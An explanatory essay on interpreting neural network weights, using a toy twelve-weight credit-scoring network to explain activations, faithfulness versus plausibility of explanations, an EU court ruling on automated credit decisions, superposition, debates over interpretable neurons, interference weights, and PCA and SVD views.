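# Making Model Weights Understandable to People: Summaries, Low-Dimensional Views and Named Concepts

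## What weights and activations are, and what an explanation of them should do

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The first list might encode a photograph, a sentence or a credit application, and the second might hold a score for each possible answer. The program computes the second list by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple fixed rules. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which many papers call parameters. The weights are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Language models have from millions to trillions of weights, according to *Paper Summary*, a 2026 post by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models.

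Anyone who has a copy of a network can print all of these numbers and, given enough time, repeat every step of the arithmetic by hand, but this doesn't help much in understanding the network's behaviour. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in an introduction to its research that it knows the mathematics of a trained network exactly but doesn't know why that mathematics produces the behaviour it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Most of its terms can be illustrated with a network small enough to write out in full.

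### A network with twelve weights

Suppose a phone company uses a network to accept or refuse people who apply for a contract. The network is invented, and far too small for real use. It takes in two numbers: the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, and how many times the applicant has moved house in the past five years. It keeps them in a running list with an income slot and a moves slot. These are all its weights:

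| What the network computes | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | −1 × income slot | 2 × moves slot |
| Neuron B | 1 × income slot | −2 × moves slot |
| Amount added to the income slot | 0 × neuron A | 1 × neuron B |
| Amount added to the moves slot | 2 × neuron A | 0 × neuron B |
| Accept score | 1 × income slot | 0 × moves slot |
| Refuse score | 0 × income slot | 1 × moves slot |

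For an applicant with an income of 3 and two moves, the list starts as (3, 2). Neuron A comes to −3 + 4 = 1. Neuron B comes to 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0 because both neurons follow the common rule of replacing negative results with zero. Neuron A then adds 2 × 1 to the moves slot, neuron B adds nothing, and the list becomes (3, 4). The accept score is 3 and the refuse score is 4, so the output is a refusal.

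Every number in the table is a weight. The numbers the network computed for this one applicant (the 1, the 0, the updated list) are activations. Neurons A and B together form a layer. A weight matrix is a grid of weights that connects one set of activations to the next, and the table holds three, each two by two. The running list is called the residual stream. Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep one such list for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the input, and every layer takes its inputs from the list and adds its results back. The two final scores are logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. Here the logit for refusal is higher by 1, which gives refusal a probability of about 73%. A language model has one logit for every token that could come next.

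Neuron A minus neuron B always equals twice the moves minus the income, whoever the applicant is and whichever neuron is at zero. Neither neuron gives that quantity alone. This difference is an example of a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single quantity that can be high or low. In the small language models that Anthropic studied, such combinations were much easier to interpret than single neurons.

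Real networks differ from this one mostly in size. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a single-layer transformer built to be as simple as possible. Its residual stream is 256 numbers long, and it has 4,096 logits and about 2.9 million weights.

### One output, one part or the whole model

People may want different things from an explanation of a network. The refused applicant wants to know about one output, so her explanation is a trace of how the network produced it. Two moves on an income of 3 brought neuron A to 1, which added 2 to the refuse score. Without that addition, acceptance would have won by 3 to 2. If she had moved once instead of twice, neuron A would have been at 0, neuron B at 1, and the scores 4 to 1 in her favour.

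An explanation of neuron A should cover both what makes it active and what effect it has. The neuron is active when twice the number of moves exceeds the income, and it then raises the refuse score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats these two parts of an explanation as separate research problems.

A regulator would ask how the network treats any applicant, and for this network a little algebra gives the answer. If twice the moves is no more than the income, neuron A outputs zero and the network accepts. Otherwise the refuse score is moves + 2 × (2 × moves − income), or 5 × moves − 2 × income, while the accept score is just the income. The network therefore refuses whenever the moves exceed three-fifths of the income.

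Surveys of the field make similar distinctions. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) separate explanations of how a network processes a particular input from explanations of what information the network contains. They compare the first kind to a program's execution trace and the second to its data structures. Sharkey and colleagues describe how interest has shifted over time from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a whole class of problems.

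The weights are the natural thing to study for the regulator's question. When the example's input changed from two house moves to one, every activation changed but the table of weights stayed the same. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural global components of a network because they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, also argues for studying weights. Nobody can understand a network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with their length. The one-layer transformer above, with its 4,096 tokens, can take more than 10^36 different inputs of only ten tokens. Its 2.9 million weights are a lot to read, but they are finite and determine what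 happens on all of those inputs. Olah compares weights to a program's compiled binary and activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* makes much the same comparison, with source code for weights and runtime variables for activations.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as plain text, without any way to run that network, and compares the task to reading a program rather than watching it run.

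Still, Olah is clear that weights are not enough by themselves. A weight of 2 between the moves slot and neuron A means nothing to a reader who doesn't know that the slot holds house moves, so someone must first work out what the activations at both ends stand for. Strong connections in the weights also may not match what happens on a real input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) checked this on one prompt, "The team completed all". Some of the active connections depended on the earlier words, but a link that stood out in the weights, between two internal features tied to the word "all", was also active on the prompt. This is encouraging, but one prompt is weak evidence. A further obstacle in larger networks is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

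### Faithful, plausible and brief

The standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Brevity also matters because people can keep only a limited amount in mind. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explanations should be simple enough that a researcher can inspect them and notice when something behaves unexpectedly, but a faithful account of a model's circuitry can be too large to understand.

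Suppose the phone company tells refused applicants that income counts for them and house moves count against them, with equal weight. This explanation is false because it leaves out the neurons, though it is short, sounds fair and matches the last two rows of the table, where each slot feeds its score with a weight of 1. By this explanation, the applicant with an income of 3 and two moves should have got her contract. There are 25 possible applicants with whole-number incomes from 1 to 5 and between zero and four moves. If ties count as refusals, the explanation gives the right decision for 21 of them and predicts acceptance for the other four, whom the network refuses. Someone who tested it on a few typical cases would probably believe it.

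The table fails in the opposite way. It is perfectly faithful, because it is the network, but few applicants could use its twelve numbers to work out why they were refused, let alone find the three-fifths rule. Gilpin and colleagues point out that revealing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. For ResNet, an image classifier their survey uses as its example, that would mean a table of about 50 million entries and some 10 billion operations for a single image, which would explain nothing to a person.

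The three-fifths rule is brief and right about every decision, but strictly speaking it doesn't describe how the network makes them. A network with no neurons that simply compared 3 × income with 5 × moves would make the same decisions in a different way. The rule is enough for an applicant, but an engineer who plans to change one of the weights needs to know how the network computes its decisions.

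Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an explanation may give up to be readable. Gilpin and colleagues accept the trade-off, and want researchers to judge a method by how it performs across the whole range from simplest to most complete. They require that users be able to understand the limits of a simplified explanation, and consider it unethical to offer one merely to win trust. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to plausibility as a goal at all, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. Their earlier paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but wrong, she may be worse off than with an unconvincing one.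 Jacovi and Goldberg's position seems right, at least for auditing. A true account of the phone network sounds odd because moving house counts for so much, and an auditor needs to see that oddness.

Faithfulness is harder to check than to define, because nobody can observe a large model's "true reasoning process" and compare an explanation with it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. One test, simulatability, measures how well someone with the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The equal-weight explanation would score a respectable 84% on the 25 applicants.

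*From Approximation to Emergence* defines another test, the completeness test, which replaces every internal quantity that the explanation leaves out with values from a neutral baseline and checks whether the behaviour survives. The equal-weight story leaves out both neurons, so the test sets them to zero. The applicant with an income of 3 and two moves is now accepted, by 3 to 2, so the story fails. For an applicant with an income of 3 and one move, however, the decision doesn't change. Because a completeness test covers only the inputs that someone tries, the paper recommends pairing it with prompts chosen to expose other mechanisms.

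### A duty to explain: case C-203/22

A real dispute in Austria closely resembled the invented one. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court-appointed expert said the firm should hand over, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score. The Vienna court hearing the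 case asked the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the law requires.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm does not meet this duty by just giving her a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the duty as requiring neither the algorithm itself nor a formula she cannot use. The firm must explain the assessment however complex its system is, and if the assessment it described to CK was not the one that led to the refusal, it must explain how the actual one reached its result.

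The judgment concerns a credit score, and nothing in it depends on the score coming from a neural network. The judges do not use the researchers' terms, but "actually applied" is very close to a demand for faithfulness, and "concise" is a demand for brevity. A convincing story that doesn't match the real assessment fails. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The invented applicant, for example, could be told that she would have got the contract if she had moved house one time fewer. This explains one output, which is all the customer has a right to here, and leaves the rest of the model unexplained. A firm that pleads trade secrets must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer sees. The Vienna court still has to settle CK's case because,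 as the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, the Court in Luxembourg does not decide the dispute itself.

Researchers have tried several ways to turn the full list of weights into something a person can use. Some draw low-dimensional views, which compress many numbers into a picture. Others look for named concepts among the activations or split the weights into parts small enough to read. The most recent work uses language models to write prose descriptions of a network's internals.

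## Why the weights themselves tell a reader little

A little algebra was enough to find the three-fifths rule in the phone company's network. Nobody can do that for a language model, and people usually explain why with five claims. A large network has too many weights, and none of them is labeled. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. What a weight does depends on the input. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A large weight may be noise even when we understand both ends of the connection. These claims are not equally strong, and researchers have publicly disputed the one about neurons since October 2026.

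### Too many weights and no labels

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson built a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. A person reading one weight per second without a break would need 34 days to read them all. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights and would take roughly 250 years.

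The phone network was readable largely because its slots had names, but a real network has names only at its inputs and outputs. About 2.1 million of the tiny transformer's weights lie in the two matrices that connect its 4,096 tokens to the residual stream and the residual stream to the logits. Each of those weights connects a known token to one of 256 numbered slots, and nobody knows in advance what a slot such as 143 stands for.

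Length alone is a weak reason to call weights unreadable, since engineers cope with long programs by reading one function at a time. Researchers can also add labels later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion weights, and write a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. So researchers can work on the missing labels, at least for neurons. But even with perfect labels, a model like this has too many weights for anyone to read them all by hand.

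### Different weights, same function

Engineers call the rule of replacing negative results with zero ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Take a neuron that multiplies its input x by 2, applies ReLU and passes the result on with a weight of 3. Its contribution is 3 × ReLU(2x), which is 6 when x is 1 and 0 when x is −1. A neuron with an incoming weight of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 1 × ReLU(6x), which is also 6 and 0. The two agree for every x. Multiplying by a positive number c never changes a sign, so ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), and therefore

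3 × ReLU(2x) = ReLU(3 × 2x) = 1 × ReLU(6x).

The neuron with the larger incoming weight is no more sensitive to x than the other, although a reader who saw that the weight was three times as large might conclude that it was. The incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU neuron can be rescaled against each other in this way. Many current language models instead multiply two weighted sums together inside each neuron, and there the same rescaling works between one of those sums and the outgoing weights, even with a negative c.

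The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. If neurons A and B of the phone network swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every decision stays the same. A layer with h neurons has h! equivalent orderings (h × (h − 1) × … × 1). That is 2 for the phone network, 3,628,800 for a layer of ten neurons, and a number with 2,640 digits for the 1,024 neurons in the tiny transformer.

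Even what each slot of the residual stream holds is a matter of choice. Suppose the phone company's engineer stores income plus moves in the first slot and income minus moves in the second. Neuron A's incoming weights change from −1 and 2 to 0.5 and −1.5. For the applicant with an income of 3 and two moves, the slots now hold 5 and 1, and neuron A comes to 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, as before. With matching changes to the other weights, the network makes the same decision for everybody, although no slot now holds income or moves alone.

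The rewritings leave some quantities unchanged, and someone reading a single network can work with those and ignore the rest. The product of incoming and outgoing weight is 6 in both versions of the first neuron, and the total effect of an input on a neuron, or of a neuron on a score, doesn't depend on how the engineer arranges the slots between them. Comparing two networks number by number is harder, because they could compute the same function and look nothing alike.

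An engineer also can't mix neurons the way she can mix slots, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For the same applicant, neuron A comes to 1 and neuron B to −1 before ReLU. Applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1, while adding first and then applying ReLU gives 0. Researchers call coordinates like these neurons a privileged basis, and this is the main theoretical reason to hope that single neurons might mean something.

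### A weight's effect depends on the input

The weight of 2 from the moves slot to neuron A is the same for all applicants, but its effect varies. For someone with an income of 3, a first house move raises neuron A's value before ReLU from −3 to −1. ReLU turns both values into zero, so the neuron's output doesn't change. A second move raises the output from 0 to 1, and a third raises it from 1 to 3. In a transformer, a weight's effect also depends on attention, the mechanism that sets how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Attention changes with the prompt, so information takes different routes through the network.

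In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that a direction in a model's activations can have one effect at one strength and a different effect at another. He worked with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applies it. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a task of their own but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary directions are so erratic, and he grants that simple steering usually works well.

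A conditional effect can still be perfectly readable. "Neuron A matters only when twice the moves exceeds the income" is like any other condition in a computer program. Neurons also vary less than one might expect. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), each neuron in a transformer sits in an MLP layer and always adds the same fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The input determines only the size and sign of that activation.

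This reply works well for a single neuron but less well over dozens of layers, each with its own conditions, because the later layers respond to the added vector differently on different inputs. Researchers often avoid this problem by fixing one input and treating every condition as settled. This can explain why one applicant was refused, but it doesn't give the regulator a rule that applies to all applicants.

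### One neuron, several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a label for it is of limited use. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nobody can tell from a weight leading out of that neuron whether the connection concerns cats or cars.

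The leading explanation has been superposition. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which can take negative values, and has to represent three features. The two activations can be drawn as a point on a plane. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

- feature 1 = (1, 0)
- feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow to the activations. A later part of the network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5.

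| Features present | The two activations | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the two false readings of −0.5, and the feature is recovered perfectly. With two present, ReLU removes the −1, but both features appear at half their strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel, and the layer looks the same as when no features are present.

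The errors get worse with more features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together may come out as "apple". This can happen if the concepts are represented by five arrows 72 degrees apart. When two concepts with one other between them are both present, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the absent concept between them gets 0.62.

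A network can still gain from this arrangement if features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is present in 2% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about one input in 845, and the layer handles all the rest without error. If it gave each feature its own neuron, it would have to drop the third feature. But the arrangement makes the neurons harder for people to read. The first neuron is at 1 for feature 1 and at −0.5 for either of the others, so it doesn't represent any single feature.

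### The case for readable neurons

The example proves that superposition is possible and sometimes worthwhile, but much of the recent evidence suggests that the neurons of large networks mostly don't work this way.

Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who studied neurons at OpenAI in the early years of the field, argues in an October 2026 essay that he and other researchers misread their first examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In another early example from the same image model, InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the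 kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained network, by his estimate, 99 to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the reason neurons are hard to interpret, the smaller networks' neurons should have combined unrelated things.

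His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that about 90% of "poles" in Qwen3-32B (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. He attributes much of what still looks like a mixture to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs had nothing in common.

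The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata himself says, because it depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one calls a single job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer a test that doesn't require these judgements. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is" as the next word. They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this difference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the difference almost perfectly, and removing those 200 while keeping the rest nearly eliminated it. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find cleaner units than neurons, did no better.

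Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons for two reasons, according to Arora and colleagues. Some comparisons measured a layer's output after it had been mixed into the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary, instead of the neurons' own activations. This choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger. The comparisons also estimated influence with a noisy method. Arora and colleagues then traced how the model finds the capital of a given city's state, and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state. They could change the answer by changing those neurons. These results suggest that neurons can be useful units of analysis, although a small circuit isn't automatically readable and the grammar test uses simple template sentences.

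*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John", so it is less polysemantic than its activations suggest. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread across more neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts.

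These readings have practical uses. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the field's understanding of the best models at under 0.01% of what goes on inside them. A more specific challenge concerns how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's "expert" neurons, which are active only for the tokens the model sends to them,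 and the loss (the measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number that had to stay rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for every token.

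Nobody will read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, though each neuron could still have a clear meaning. That number is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit, which explains only a choice between two verb forms rather than a whole prediction. The evidence so far suggests that the old claim that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures is wrong for recent language models, at least when the neurons are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues, who side with Cammarata, still find some polysemantic neurons. Their number is unsettled, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

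### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even if every component had a clear meaning, a reader would still want to know how strongly each component acts on each other one. The virtual weight between two components measures this, and it is the product of the weight matrices between them. In the phone network, neuron A adds 2 to the moves slot per unit of activation, and the refuse score reads that slot with a weight of 1, so the virtual weight from neuron A to the refuse score is 2 × 1 = 2.

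Virtual weights can be misleading even though they have labels at both ends. Suppose a network only has to copy the three features from the earlier example through the two neurons. Nine virtual weights connect the three incoming features to the three outgoing ones. Three of them equal 1 and do the copying. The other six equal −0.5 and connect unrelated features. They exist only because three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights.

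Olah and colleagues trained a larger version of this copying network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and then trained it again from a different random start. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one bore no relation to those in the other. In this case, people could find the useful weights by ignoring small weights or by training twice. But in a more complicated toy network, which they designed to resemble what they had seen in a real model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. They present all of this as preliminary.

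Turner, Wu and Batson studied a trained one-layer transformer language model. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 more readable features from a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer's computation. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the transformer's output exactly. The model's 2.9 million weights became about 331 million because each pair of components has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. About 105 million of these determine which tokens attend to which, and another 168 million describe what attention passes on.

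Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that ends at a logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the component that the weight comes from, p is the probability that the model gives to the token at the other end, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. The factor p × (1 − p) is what separates effectiveness from size. With s equal to 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 200 times as much.

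The other score, helpfulness, is the average change in the model's loss from removing the weight. The weight was helping if the loss rises and doing harm if it falls.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN" the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a logit is the one for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the network suppress "utions", and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top, and "T" ranked first and "E" second. Poor labels can't explain this case, since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. The 16.8 million direct connections from tokens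 to logits all pass through 256 slots, so training can't set each one separately.

The largest weights into a feature sometimes don't show a reader how it works. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code, but the largest positive weights leading to it come from positions in the text. Other inputs, which arrive through attention, nearly cancel these. The weight from the line-break token itself is small, and the weights from other kinds of white space are strongly negative. The feature depends on attention to signal that the text is code, and the negative weights stop it from becoming active on the wrong tokens.

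In other cases the largest weights make sense. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights towards the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, and its most negative weights towards tokens such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Turner and colleagues note that some popular methods rely on virtual weights being readable in this way, so calling large weights meaningless would be an exaggeration. But someone who has only the weights can't tell whether a given list resembles the one for Chinese or the one for "IN", because both scores require running the model on a lot of text.

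Much of the noise can be removed with little effect on the model's performance. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (their unit of loss), and deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of random guessing. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, some 17 times as many weights as the transformer originally had. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, close to the original number, the model became much worse.

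Better scoring probably won't help much, because so many of the weights help somewhat. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half (47.6%) had positive average helpfulness. The benefit is very uneven, and Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of it. That is still some 8 million weights, and the researchers warn that removing many weights together may have effects these estimates miss. They suspect the real obstacle is the choice of components. If the model treats tokens in groups, such as by language or part of speech, a token-by-token description needs a huge number of separate weights to express one simple rule.

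### Which of the claims survive

The serious obstacles to reading weights are still that there are so many of them, that their effects depend on the input, and that they interfere with one another. Different sets of weights can compute the same function, but this does little to stop anyone from reading a single network. The claim that neurons mix concepts too thoroughly to separate has weakened the most.

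Readable neurons would make labelling much easier, but they wouldn't remove interference. Suppose the tiny transformer had a second layer of 1,024 neurons, and every neuron in both layers was perfectly clear. The more than one million virtual weights from the first layer to the second would come from only about 524,000 actual weights, through the same 256 slots, so many of those connections would have to be compromises. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues for this combination of readable neurons and interference. She expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Her view is partly a conjecture from toy models, though it fits both the evidence for readable neurons and the weight from "IN" to "utions". The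 direct evidence for harmful interference in a trained transformer comes from one very small model, and nobody has measured how much harmful interference there is in a large one.

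## Low-dimensional views of weights and activations

The number of weights is one of the main obstacles to reading them, so researchers often start with fewer numbers. Dimensionality reduction replaces each long list of numbers with a much shorter one, usually two or three numbers that fit on a plot, and tries to keep some chosen property of the originals. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), treats the choice of what to keep and what to discard as the foundation of every such method. Some methods keep the overall spread of the data. Others try to keep the distances between all pairs of points, or only which points are close together.

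A flat map of activations can't always show correctly which ones are near each other. Suppose one list of activations has six neighbours within a distance of 1, none of which are that close to each other. This is possible in six dimensions. If the first point is at zero and each neighbour is at a distance of 1 along its own axis, any two neighbours are 1.41 apart. On a page, any six points around a centre include two whose directions from the centre are within 60 degrees of each other. If both are within 1 of the centre, they are also within 1 of each other, so they look like neighbours when they aren't. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, show that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can keep neighbours near and everything else far, whichever algorithm is used.

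### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight axes along which the data varies most. For example, a layer with two neurons might produce the activations (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2) for four inputs. Each neuron's average activation is zero. The first neuron's variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the second's is also 2.5. Their covariance, the average product of their activations, is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2. These numbers form the covariance matrix, with rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5).

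PCA then finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions it scales without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), a scaling factor of 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), a factor of 0.5. These factors, called eigenvalues, are the variances along the two directions. They add up to 5, so the (1, 1) direction carries 90% of the variance.

A view that keeps only the first axis puts (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the same place, 2.12, and the other two inputs at −2.12. Losing the difference between (2, 1) and (1, 2) matters if the network uses it later. For example, a neuron in the next layer with incoming weights of 1 and −1 computes 1 for (2, 1) and −1 for (1, 2), which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. This neuron's output depends only on the axis with 10% of the variance. PCA doesn't take later weights into account, so we can't conclude from high variance alone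 that a direction is important to the model, let alone that it means something.

In real models, two axes may capture very little of the variance, so a PCA plot is hard to judge without the percentage they capture. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a list of 768 numbers. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blur. In a dataset of mouse brain cells that had already been reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two captured 49.1% and separated three major classes of cell.

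PCA also fails on the three features that share two neurons as arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose each input contains exactly one of the features, and all three are equally common. The average is then (0, 0). The first neuron's variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5, the second's is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.5, and the covariance is (0 − 0.43 + 0.43) / 3 = 0. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, so PCA can't single out any axis. Software will still print two axes, but they'll reflect rounding errors or chance differences in the sample.

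Making one feature more common breaks the tie, but the principal axes still don't match all three features. If half of the inputs contain feature 1 and a quarter contain each of the others, the first axis is feature 1's arrow. The second axis must be at right angles to the first, so it runs parallel to the line between the tips of the other two arrows. Neither of those features has its own axis. Two neurons can yield at most two principal components, whereas sparse autoencoders expand a few neurons into a longer list of directions.

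### Splitting a weight matrix into simple pieces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) does for a weight matrix roughly what PCA does for activations. It writes any matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with the direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. All the directions have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

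The phone company's network shows a use and a weakness of the SVD. Its first matrix, from the two slots to neurons A and B, has the rows (−1, 2) and (1, −2). A single piece with singular value 3.16 reproduces it. This piece computes twice the moves minus the income, then pushes neuron A up and neuron B down by equal amounts. The SVD finds, without any help, the direction that neither neuron represents alone. The second matrix, from the neurons back to the slots, has two pieces. One, with singular value 2, runs from neuron A to the moves slot, and the other, with singular value 1, runs from neuron B to the income slot.

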